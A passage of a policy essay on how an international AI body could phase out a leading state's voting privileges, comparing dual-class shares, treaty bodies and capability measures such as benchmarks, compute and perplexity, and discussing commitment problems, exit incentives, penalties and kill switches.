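Evidence on company value gives some support to a time limit. *Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) cites research by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, which finds that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than comparable companies and lose this premium as they age. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after going public, dual-class companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. Founders who accept a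 sunset may run better companies for other reasons, so the clause itself may not explain the gap. *Extending Dual Class Stock* describes the evidence on whether dual-class shares help or harm companies overall as mixed.

Sunset clauses are sometimes removed before their date, though some have taken effect, as at the review site Yelp. Alphabet, Google's parent company, prolonged its founders' control by issuing non-voting shares, which let it pay staff and buy companies without diluting the founders' votes. Facebook proposed something similar but withdrew it to settle a lawsuit.

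The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising company, originally ended the founder's extra votes once his class of shares fell below a tenth of the total. In December 2020, shareholders voted to replace this trigger with a fixed end date of December 2025, in a package that needed two thirds of the voting power (The Trade Desk, 2020). A Delaware court upheld the change in 2022 because independent directors had negotiated it and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reported that, four months before the end date, the company was asking for another ten years and had combined the request with an unrelated change on jury trials. Shareholders approved the amended articles that September, according to Simply Wall St, and the founder's extra votes now last until December 2035.

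Berger and colleagues propose that the original charter state who must approve an extension, by what majority and on what grounds, such as the company's results or the founder's continued commitment. They argue that founders who can't predict how hard it will be to get an extension will insist on a longer term at the outset. (One of the three is a partner in the law firm that represented The Trade Desk's founder.) Similarly, a leading AI state might accept a five-year veto instead of a fifteen-year one if it knew the conditions for keeping it. But the conditions would also show the leader what it had to arrange to get an extension. Whether rivals would believe the end date would therefore depend partly on safeguards against the leader extending its own term.

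States would have less protection than shareholders do. An investor who dislikes an extension can sue in an established court or sell the shares. A state could leave an AI body, but whatever the leader built would still affect it.

### How the time limits turned out

These eight cases were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how often such privileges end on time. In the three that did, the holder could not extend the privilege alone. That limit doesn't guarantee an on-time end, because nuclear powers and The Trade Desk's founder also needed other people's votes for an extension and got them.

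| Case | Privilege | Term | Did it end on time? | Who could have stopped it from ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal | American majority on the board | to the end of 1999 | Yes | The United States and Panama together |
| EU Council | Old voting weights, which favoured Poland over Germany | to October 2014, with a fallback to March 2017 | Yes | All members together |
| Coal and Steel Community | Need for a large producer's support | 50 years, to July 2002 | Yes | All members together |
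| Coffee agreements | Brazil's large export quota | a few years at a time | Reduced at renewals, then ended when members suspended all quotas in 1989 | Exporters and importers together |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states' right to nuclear weapons | 25 years, to 1995 | No, made indefinite | A majority of the parties, which extended it |
| UN Charter | Five permanent members' veto | vote on a review conference after ten years | No end date, and no conference | Any permanent member |
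| Internet names | American approval of changes to the root zone | to September 2000 | No, sixteen years late | The United States alone |
| The Trade Desk | Founder's extra votes | to December 2025 | No, extended to 2035 | Shareholders, who voted for the extension |

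## Votes tied to measured AI capability

A capability trigger would cut the leader's votes only when rivals had measurably caught up, rather than on a fixed schedule regardless of what happens in AI. A leader that stayed far ahead could keep its privilege for longer, and a rival that caught up quickly would not have to wait for a set date. Three organisations already give states seats or votes according to their nuclear technology, industry or oil consumption.

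### Bodies that already measure their members

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Its statute reserves some seats on its Board of Governors for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the outgoing board chooses these members every year. Each governor has one vote, so an advanced state gains a reliable place on the board but no extra voting weight.

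Mayhew (2026) uses the agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* to show that governments argued about these seats from the start. During the drafting of the statute in 1956, Egypt wanted any state that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "in the atomic age a colonial situation". The final text did not name a statistic or an outside judge to determine which states qualified for the seats.

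The list then barely changed. The ten states that held these seats in 1957 all still held them in 1973, although Argentina had Brazil's place in 1963. Italy and West Germany joined them in 1973 without displacing anyone, because members had amended the statute. The amendment raised the number of seats for the most advanced members from five to nine and added a seat for any region that the nine left out. Another amendment in 1984 made room for China. In 1969, the United States was already calling the holders of the reserved seats "11 de facto permanent members".

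The most advanced states' share of the board's seats fell from 43 to 35 percent between 1957 and 1973, but enlarging the board spared every government the embarrassment of losing its seat. A cut in voting weight is harder to disguise, because the weights always total 100 percent and anyone can see whose share fell.

In 1919 the founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, reserved eight places on its Governing Body for states of "chief industrial importance", and a committee in London tried to define the term using statistics. *The Development Dichotomy* (Gidney, 2022) reports that the committee chose four absolute measures (industrial workers, horsepower, length of railway and size of the merchant fleet) and three relative ones, such as horsepower compared with population. The highest state on each measure received 100 points and the others a proportion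 of that, with double points for workers, horsepower and ships.

In practice the points had little effect on the selection. A British official involved in it admitted that there had been too little data and that the organisers had picked states "popularly supposed to be" important. They included Switzerland for its history of labour regulation and Japan partly because it was a great power. When it became clear that the United States would probably not join, the Governing Body gave the American seat to Denmark, although India and several other states ranked higher.

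India, then a British colony whose delegation London had appointed, challenged the list. It claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the ILO left out artisans and most farm workers, which cut the figure to 8 million. The statistician Corrado Gini designed eight new measures. An ILO committee thought them better than the old ones but dropped them because the data were too hard to collect. There were only eight seats, and on the old measures India came eighth if the committee added up points and eleventh if it compared rankings. India has held a seat since 1922, according to its Ministry of Labour and Employment.

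The ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* now reserves ten of the 28 government seats on the Governing Body for states of chief industrial importance. The Governing Body redraws the list of these states only "as occasion requires", with no fixed review cycle. In the spring of 2026 it decided to do so again, with the help of a committee of experts, and put the decision on its November agenda, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). In *India's intervention on GB.356/INS/5*, Sharma asked on the Indian government's behalf what developments justified the exercise, and urged caution and consensus. India had itself demanded a reassessment of the list a century earlier, when it did not hold one of these seats.

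The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded in 1974 to cope with oil shortages, comes closest to a vote weighted by capacity. Each founder received three general votes plus a share of another 100 based on its oil consumption. The United States had 48 of those 100, but the equal general votes reduced its share of the total to 34 percent (51 of 148). The treaty requires the governing board to review the distribution every year, but any change must be unanimous, so a country that would lose votes can block it. The largest mismatch between oil consumption and votes is China's. It is the world's second-largest oil consumer but has no votes, because full membership is open only to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

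In all three bodies, the power to change the list or the weights has stayed with members who already benefit from them. Measurement was also easier for these bodies than it would be for an AI body, because railways, reactors and barrels of oil can be counted.

### Candidate measures for AI

AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between models, because they get nearly everything right. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, and the difference between the two predicts the model's score. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch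 Capabilities Index.

Such an index can show who is ahead, but it can't determine voting shares by itself. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3. If the leading state's best model scored 149 and its only rival's scored 127, the leader would have 54 percent of the combined points. But only differences between scores matter on this kind of scale, so subtracting 100 from every score would describe the models just as well and give the leader 64 percent. Negotiators could shift the leader's voting share by ten percentage points just by choosing where the scale starts. A treaty would need an agreed table for converting gaps in scores into votes, and members would bargain over each entry.

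On rankings of this sort the United States and China are close, to judge by Kimi K3's third place in August 2026.

Computing power is the easiest measure to put into a voting rule because it divides into shares. It also favours the United States. Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The estimate is old for this field and covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power. A treaty would also have to settle whether chips count for the country that owns them or the country where they are located, since American companies run data centres abroad.

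The bigger objection is that more chips don't reliably mean better AI. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the link between computing power and capability has been weakening. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as training on machine-generated data or on a stronger model's answers, and the same amount of computing adds more capability in some uses than in others. A country with a quarter of the leader's chips could therefore be much closer to the leader in capability than in chips.

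Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the chance rises to one in two. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text.

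Perplexity became a political question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

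Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan argued in particular that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

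A voting rule would require the measure to do more than these proposals do, none of which concerned votes. To stay within a limit on its own progress, a company mainly has to compare its new model with its previous ones. For that reason, the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) argues that it would be fine at first if scores from different companies were not comparable, but votes would depend entirely on comparing those scores. The scores vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into pieces, so a difference between an American and a Chinese model might have nothing to do with ability.

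Plenty of evidence shows that perplexity misses a lot of AI capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, though their capability scores differed by 22 points, and Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the front of the field, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result may not hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a rival could make half of its progress without any change in its models' perplexity.

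OpenAI's figures don't show the gap between American and Chinese models. The company tested its models on text from its own code, and outsiders can't test a Chinese model on the same text because they don't have it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies. That test would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

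Any of these measures can also give a lead in months, which is the time since the leader first reached the rival's current best score. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. A lead in months is easy to explain to a parliament, and it doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

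The same lead in months can represent very different amounts of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A six-month lead was therefore a gap in loss of 0.011 at the old pace and is 0.078 at the new one. If progress sped up this much after an agreement was signed, a six-month trigger would take effect at a gap about seven times as large as its drafters had in mind. The lead also grows by a month every month until the rival releases something better, and can then shrink by half a year overnight, so an average over the year would be fairer than a single day's measurement.

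### A measure combined with a calendar

A treaty could use a capability measure without depending on it completely. Under one such rule, the leader's voting weight each year is the lowest of three numbers:

weight this year = min(weight last year, calendar cap, measured share)

The leader starts at 52 percent in the table, as in Forethought's plan. The caps fall by four points a year, and the measured shares are invented.

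| Year | Calendar cap | Leader's measured share | Weight under the combined rule | Weight under measured share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 48% | 55% | 48% | 55% |
| 2 | 44% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 36% | 45% | 35% | 45% |

If votes depend only on each member's measured share of AI capability, the leader gains votes for two years, loses 23 points in the third and recovers ten in the fourth. It can pass ordinary decisions alone in the first two years, when its technical lead is largest and the other members have the most to fear from it. The rule does not ensure that the leader's privilege will ever decline.

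The combined rule ends the leader's sole control of ordinary decisions in the first year. At first, the calendar alone determines the leader's share of votes, because the measured share is above the calendar's cap. In the third year, the measured share falls below the cap and reduces the leader's votes to 35 percent, five points lower than under the calendar alone. When the measured share recovers to 45 percent, the leader stays at 35 percent because the rule never restores lost votes.

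If major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the caps keep falling, the leader's veto ends in the fifth year at the latest, as it would under a plain cut of four points a year. The capability measure can only bring that date forward, so rivals get a guarantee that doesn't depend on test results. The rule would also apply without a vote, unlike the IMF's economic formula, which only informs a negotiation.

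The leader would mainly complain that one low reading permanently reduces its votes. Suppose the 35 in the third year was a fluke caused by a strong Chinese release a week before the test. If the rule used the average of the latest two years, the third-year figure would be 46.5 and the fourth-year figure 40. Both are at or above the caps, so the leader would have 40 percent in the third year and 36 percent in the fourth. Averaging protects the leader against flukes but also delays the cut when a rival really has caught up.

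The rule also has to cover a change of leader. If the caps applied only to the United States, China could overtake it, reach a measured share of 58 percent and claim 58 percent of the votes. Applying the calendar cap to every member would hold China to 40 percent in the third year. China would still have more votes than the United States, which seems right if votes should follow capability, but American negotiators might disagree.

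The treaty needs a default rule for years when the parties cannot agree on a measurement. If the calendar cap applied in those years, a leader that expected a measured share of 35 percent in the third year could refuse to cooperate and get 40 percent. Setting the default eight points below the cap would remove that incentive, because refusing would leave the leader with 32 percent and no veto. However, its rivals would then gain from sabotaging the measurement. The treaty would need someone with the authority to decide who was to blame, and that person would face considerable pressure.

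### How governments could distort the measurement

A government with unreleased models could choose how much of its lead to report. OpenAI's published figures include an internal model that is ahead of anything it has released, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. A government would face a similar trade-off between votes and secrecy, and the combined rule would let it choose when to disclose. In the first two years of the example, the leader could hide its best model without losing votes, because its measured share was above the cap even without that model. In the third year it could reveal the model to raise its measured share and save up to five points, so the other members would learn how strong it was only when disclosure helped it keep votes.

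Rivals have reasons to exaggerate their AI capability. A state could train a model on the test questions or present a foreign company's model as its own. Meeting Egypt's old demand for proof would be quite intrusive here, because inspectors would have to examine training data and methods that companies guard closely. If each member's contribution to the budget rose with its measured share, as members' costs did at INTELSAT, exaggeration would be expensive, though a state that badly wanted votes might still pay.

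A rival might also want to look weaker than it is, for example if a high score brought inspections or limits on training. Larsen and colleagues give an example of how a developer could fake a poor perplexity score. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had deliberately obscured. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a developer can have honest reasons for changing how it trains a model.

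Export controls could do more damage than false reporting, because they change the capability being measured. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, citing national security. Suppose votes were proportional to computing power, the leader had 55 units and the rest of the world 45, and foreign buyers ordered another 10 units from the leader's companies. If the leader allowed the sale, its share would fall from 55 to 50 percent, and it could no longer make ordinary decisions alone. Every export licensing decision would affect voting shares, and rivals could not tell whether the leader had refused a licence for security reasons or to keep its votes.

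The combined rule weakens this incentive when the cap is low. With a cap of 48 percent, the leader would have 48 percent of the votes whether or not it allowed the sale. The incentive returns once the measured share falls below the cap, as in the third year of the example, when export controls could still save the leader up to five percentage points. A treaty might reduce the incentive by leaving votes unchanged when the measured share changes only slightly, or by using a measure that chip sales affect less directly. Banning export controls would be simpler in theory, but a leader that regards them as vital to its security is unlikely to sign.

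Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can narrow the gap on some measures but not others. A rival that distilled the leader's best model could come much closer on benchmarks with hardly any new chips, so the leader would lose votes under a benchmark index but keep them under a rule based on computing power. Which result is fairer depends on what the votes are for. The copy should count if votes reflect who could do harm with today's models, but it should count for much less if they reflect who could build the next generation, because the rival may still need the leader's model to copy from.

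A rival that stole the leader's model or training methods would reduce the leader's votes as well as its lead. Larsen and colleagues point out that limits on training would leave companies with discoveries they had made but not yet used, and these could leak to others. The leader could ask for a treaty rule that disregards stolen technology, but it would then have to prove the theft, probably by revealing intelligence sources. It would be easier for the leader to tighten security and share less with the other members, including the allies whose votes it needed.

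Even a measure that no one manipulates may become outdated. Perplexity barely reflected the progress made from 2023 to 2025, and computing power has become a weaker guide to capability. Members would eventually want to replace their chosen measure, and by then each would know which replacement would give it the most votes. India fell from eighth to eleventh place at the ILO because the method of combining the same data changed. A treaty could name a panel to update the measure and delay each change by several years, so that governments would find it harder to predict who would benefit. But members would then have to keep using a measure that no longer worked until the change took effect.

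A pure capability trigger would fail if the leader's lead widened, even if nobody cheated. Suppose the treaty took four percentage points of the vote from the leader in any year when its average lead was under six months. If the lead grew from seven months to twelve, the leader would never lose any points and would still have 52 percent of the vote a decade later. Under the combined rule, the caps would apply however large the lead became, so the leader's share would fall to 36 percent by the fourth year. Both outcomes assume that the leader would still honour the treaty.

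## Whether rivals would believe the schedule

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Under a decline schedule, rivals have to trust that the leader's voting privileges will be reduced years after the signing. If AI has made the leader much stronger by then, the leader may have both the power and a reason to ignore the schedule, and rivals can foresee this before they join. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

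Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows that the problem can arise without bad faith or misunderstanding. In the model, two states know each other's aims perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war. One of them will soon be stronger and can't commit to not using its extra bargaining power. The other may therefore attack while it still can, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

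Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a Balkan policy that could break up their empire. Russia might have gained from promising restraint there, but no one could have enforced the promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to adopt one. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

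Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. It can give away everything it has today, but it can promise only the share of future benefits that it could not take by force or by acting alone.

Suppose AI will bring a leader and a rival benefits worth 100 in the early years and 300 later. The rival could secure 150 of the 400 by acting at once, for example through war or sabotage. The leader would get 200, and the conflict would destroy the other 50. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 170 for the rival and 230 for the leader. But if the leader will later be able to take 270 of the 300, the rival can count on only 30 of the later benefits. Even if the leader handed over all of the early benefits, the rival could expect only 130, so it would do better to act at once.

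Powell's general condition for such a breakdown is:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state can secure on its own, M₂ is what the other state can secure on its own, and B is the total to be shared. The discount factor, δ, is 1 if the states value the future as much as the present, and lower if they value it less. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one step, and the right side measures what the two states would save by not fighting. In the example, with δ at 1, the leader's power grows by 70 and a peaceful deal saves only 50, so the deal fails. If the leader could later take only 240 of the 300, its power would grow by 40, and the rival could count on getting up to 160 and accept the deal.

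A promise to share control is therefore hardest to believe when the shift in power is large and fast. INTELSAT's members expected the American lead to shrink, which made the United States' promise of later talks easier to trust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war.

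### When the leader would stay

No court can force a powerful state to stay in an organisation, so the leader stays only while membership is worth more to it than its outside option. The table gives an invented case in which membership is worth 30 points for benefits such as shared costs and access to other members' chips, plus one point for each percentage point of the votes the leader holds.

| Stage | Leader's voting weight | Value of membership | Outside option if its lead shrinks | Outside option if its lead grows |
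|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 82 | 60 | 60 |
| After the first reduction | 40% | 70 | 45 | 80 |
| After the second reduction | 28% | 58 | 30 | 100 |

If the lead shrinks, the leader stays throughout. The advantage of membership over leaving grows from 22 points to 28, because the leader loses its ability to manage alone faster than it loses votes. If the lead grows, the leader is 10 points better off outside after the first reduction in its votes, and it leaves before the second.

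Cancelling the schedule would not help for long. With 52 percent of the votes, the leader would stay through the middle stage, because 82 is just above 80. It would leave by the last stage unless it had more than 70 percent.

The leader might not have to leave. In the middle stage, it could threaten to leave unless the others restored its weight to 51 percent, which would make membership worth 81. If they needed the leader's AI more than they wanted its votes, they might agree. The schedule would then end by amendment, without anyone breaking the treaty. The leader could also accept the cuts, lose a vote and carry on as before.

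### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

If the leader keeps its lead, rapid AI progress makes the leader's outside option more likely to grow. A state whose AI could soon do most research and office work would need fewer foreign engineers and less foreign money. A lead of a few months would also mean a larger gap in capability.

The shorter forecasts leave hardly any time for a schedule to operate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR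 guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts that chance at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

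Suppose that treaty talks began in January 2027 and took two years, about as long as INTELSAT's first agreement took. The American share would start at 52 percent in January 2029 and fall by four points each January. On the shortest forecast, AI would have overtaken human researchers before the treaty existed. In 2030, the United States would have 48 percent of the votes and a veto over any decision that needed two thirds. It would lose that veto in 2034, and by 2040 it would have 8 percent of the votes. This schedule would be quite generous to rivals if Erdil's median forecast is right, but it would give them almost nothing in time if Kokotajlo is right.

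Fast progress doesn't always favour the leader. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. The leader's outside option could then suddenly get worse, and staying in the body might become attractive again. Slow progress, meanwhile, doesn't prevent a leader from pulling ahead gradually over ten years. Even so, the forecasts in late 2026 give rivals good reason to discount the later cuts heavily.

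### If the decisive choices come early

Even a promise that everyone believes may give rivals little if the important decisions come before the leading state's votes are cut. Suppose a rival has 10 percent of the influence in the first five years and 30 percent afterwards. If half of what matters is decided in each period, its average influence is 20 percent. If four fifths is decided in the first five years, the average falls to 14 percent, and the rival would do better with a constant 16 percent.

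Most of the decisions that Forethought's draft treaty classifies as major would come early, including those about limits on the AI's values. Those limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. A member that got its votes after the body had made these decisions might have little left to decide.

One reply is to require a higher threshold for early decisions. If every share in Forethought's plan carried a vote and the threshold were 80 percent for the first five years, the founders, with 67 percent, would need another 13 percent of the vote from other states. Any states that together held more than 20 percent could block a decision from the first day, so they would not have to trust the leader to give up votes later.

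A high voting threshold protects rivals only if the leader can't act without a vote. If the leader may train new models until the members agree to stop it, the threshold protects the leader. The treaty would therefore have to prohibit large training runs by default and require the high threshold to permit them. Forethought's draft requires permission for runs above its limit but doesn't list this permission among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant it alone.

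The other reply is to make early decisions reversible. Approval of a model could expire after six months unless the members renewed it, and a contract with a developer could end at the same time as the leader's veto. Forethought wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and thinks being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

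Some decisions can't be reversed, though. Once the body publishes a model's weights, no vote can recall the copies. If a model has helped to train its successors, withdrawing it may not remove its influence from them. A military advantage could outlast the decision that produced it. Rivals need a say in decisions like these when they are made, and getting votes later is no substitute.

### What the text of the treaty can do

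If each reduction takes effect without a vote, the leader can't block it by stalling, as the United States could during the IMF's quota reviews. But an automatic cut changes only the leader's share of the vote. If that share falls from 36 to 32 percent and the other members then pass a limit on the leader's training runs, someone still has to enforce that limit.

The schedule also needs protection from amendment. Requiring separate consent from the states due to receive the leader's votes would protect it better than a high voting threshold, because the leader and its allies could not then repeal it by themselves. A company may similarly ask shareholders other than the founder to approve an extension of the founder's control. This protection would fail if the leader threatened to leave and those states gave in. Requiring all of them to consent, instead of a majority, would make such pressure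 harder to apply, but would also let a single state block a change that nearly everyone wanted.

A default rule can help when the schedule leaves something to be negotiated. Forethought's interim treaty has no such rule, but it could include one that lowers the leader's voting weight to a stated level if talks on the treaty's replacement fail. The leader would then have to make offers to avoid the drop.

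Too harsh a default would drive the leader out. In the invented case, a leader with an outside option worth 60 would stay if the default left it with 35 percent of the votes, which would make membership worth 65, but would leave if the default left it with 28 percent, which would make membership worth 58. If its outside option had risen to 100, any default that cut its votes would fail. Default rules therefore work mainly against a leader that wants to stay on better terms.

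Making the first reduction early would give rivals a benefit they could keep for a time, whatever the leader did later. If the leader in the invented case gave up 12 points at the start, when its outside option was 60, it would still prefer to stay. But it would then leave once its outside option passed 70, instead of 82.

An early cut in the leader's voting share might also show that it was serious, but only if the leader lost something by it. Fearon argues that rivals learn nothing from an announcement that a state can make without losing anything, because any state would make whatever announcement helped it most. A signal is informative if a less committed state would not want to send it. Fearon was writing about willingness to fight, but the reasoning applies here too. Under Forethought's voting rule, a fall from 52 to 48 percent would end the United States' sole control of ordinary decisions,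 so rivals would learn more from it than from a further fall to 44.

Rivals could watch the leader give up votes on schedule and still not learn whether it would accept the end of its veto. In a model Powell discusses, states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. They avoid war as long as each small transfer changes the balance only slightly, but a transfer that includes something like a mountain pass can change it abruptly and lead to war, though Powell finds that the change may have to be fairly large. Votes resemble the territory in this model. A leader can give up many of them with little effect and then lose its veto with one more cut. Rivals should worry most at that point that it will leave.

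### Penalties for leaving

A penalty for leaving the treaty makes leaving less attractive. In the growing-lead case, a penalty of more than 10 points would keep the leader in after the first reduction, but after the second it would have to exceed 42 points. A penalty set when the treaty was signed could therefore soon be too small.

One form of penalty is a deposit that the leader would lose by leaving. Forethought discusses the possibility of AI making an economy double every year. If the leader's economy grew that fast, a fixed deposit would shrink to an eighth of its original size relative to that economy in three years. A share of future profits would keep pace better, but the other members would have to be able to withhold it.

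Under Forethought's proposal, members of the project can buy the most advanced chips, and countries not in good standing are cut out of AI-related trade. Forethought also lists threats that allies could use to bring the United States into the project, including withholding chips and the machines that make them, closing their markets and banning their citizens from working on American AI. The same threats could discourage the United States from leaving, but they would weaken once American AI had helped to replace foreign suppliers or other countries had come to depend on it.

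Forethought's draft would also let the United States veto any penalty against itself as long as it had more than a third of the votes, because enforcement is a major decision. Barring an accused member from voting on its own case would fix this, but only if the leader stayed in the body while breaking the rules. If the leader left, the other members would have to bear the burden of imposing the penalty, and each might hope that another would do it.

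A required notice period would give rivals time to prepare. Two years' notice, for example, would stop the leader from lawfully leaving in the month before its veto ended, although the leader could still stop cooperating on the first day of the notice period.

### Switches and divided keys

Even with penalties, the leader could keep what the members had built together. Physical safeguards address this problem. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

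Forethought intends both measures to guard against actions by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. They also fit Fearon's theory that a rising state can gain from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because other states then have less reason to act against it. Fearon interprets in this way the old European diplomatic practice of expecting a state that gained territory to let others make compensating gains.

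With nine founders, any six could decrypt the model and any four could block decryption. The United States would count as one founder whatever its voting weight, so it could do neither alone. That is a much larger concession than cutting its share of the votes from 52 percent to 48, and it would apply from the beginning.

Divided weights would protect a stored model better than one in use. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controlled a working data centre might be able to copy it. Encryption also wouldn't stop engineers from using what they know. If most of the project's staff were American, the United States might be able to train a similar model on chips outside the project.

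A kill switch could stop a seized data centre from running, unless the United States had already disabled it. It would not affect a copy of the AI that was already elsewhere. The other founders would also have to be willing to use the switch, although they would lose their own access to the AI and might face retaliation. Forethought doesn't specify whether a single founder could shut down the machines. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project. If several had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown by persuading or intimidating only a few of them.

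The larger weakness for a schedule is that only the founders hold keys, and the founders are the United States and eight of its allies and partners. China could join only as a non-founding member, with no switch and no part of the encrypted weights. These safeguards might convince Japan or Germany that the United States could not take everything. But China would have to rely on the other founders to act against the United States on its behalf, and it is unlikely to trust them to do so. A design meant to reassure China would have to give it a key, and the American government might well refuse.

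### How China might judge the promise

China's official position is that states should have an equal say now. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said at the United Nations in September 2025 that all countries, whatever their size, strength or wealth, were entitled to contribute to decisions on AI "on an equal footing" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He also warned against AI becoming an instrument of hegemony. China's Global AI Governance Initiative (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Forethought's project would conflict with each of these points however it allocated votes, because it would aim for at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, exclude uncooperative countries from AI trade and have a restricted group of founders.

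Chinese commentators make a similar case in general terms. In 2023 the industry analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that countries behind in AI should help set the rules instead of having to obey other countries' rules. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from a Tsinghua University research centre, emphasises fairness and inclusiveness. At the launch of WAICO in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

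None of these statements is about a privilege that expires. A schedule that ended in equal votes would eventually be compatible with them, but one that stopped at 35 percent and left the United States with a permanent veto would not. Public statements are also easy to make, and Fearon discounts signals of that kind. In the same speech, Ma described China as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, where it has a veto with no end date. China evidently accepts some unequal rules when it benefits from them. It might therefore care less about when the American veto ended than about getting its own, since a veto it already held would not depend on an American promise.

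China also has WAICO as an alternative. Representatives of Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among those who signed the WAICO agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO could not give China control over American AI, but it lets China refuse an American offer without appearing to reject cooperation.

### The United States' record of leaving

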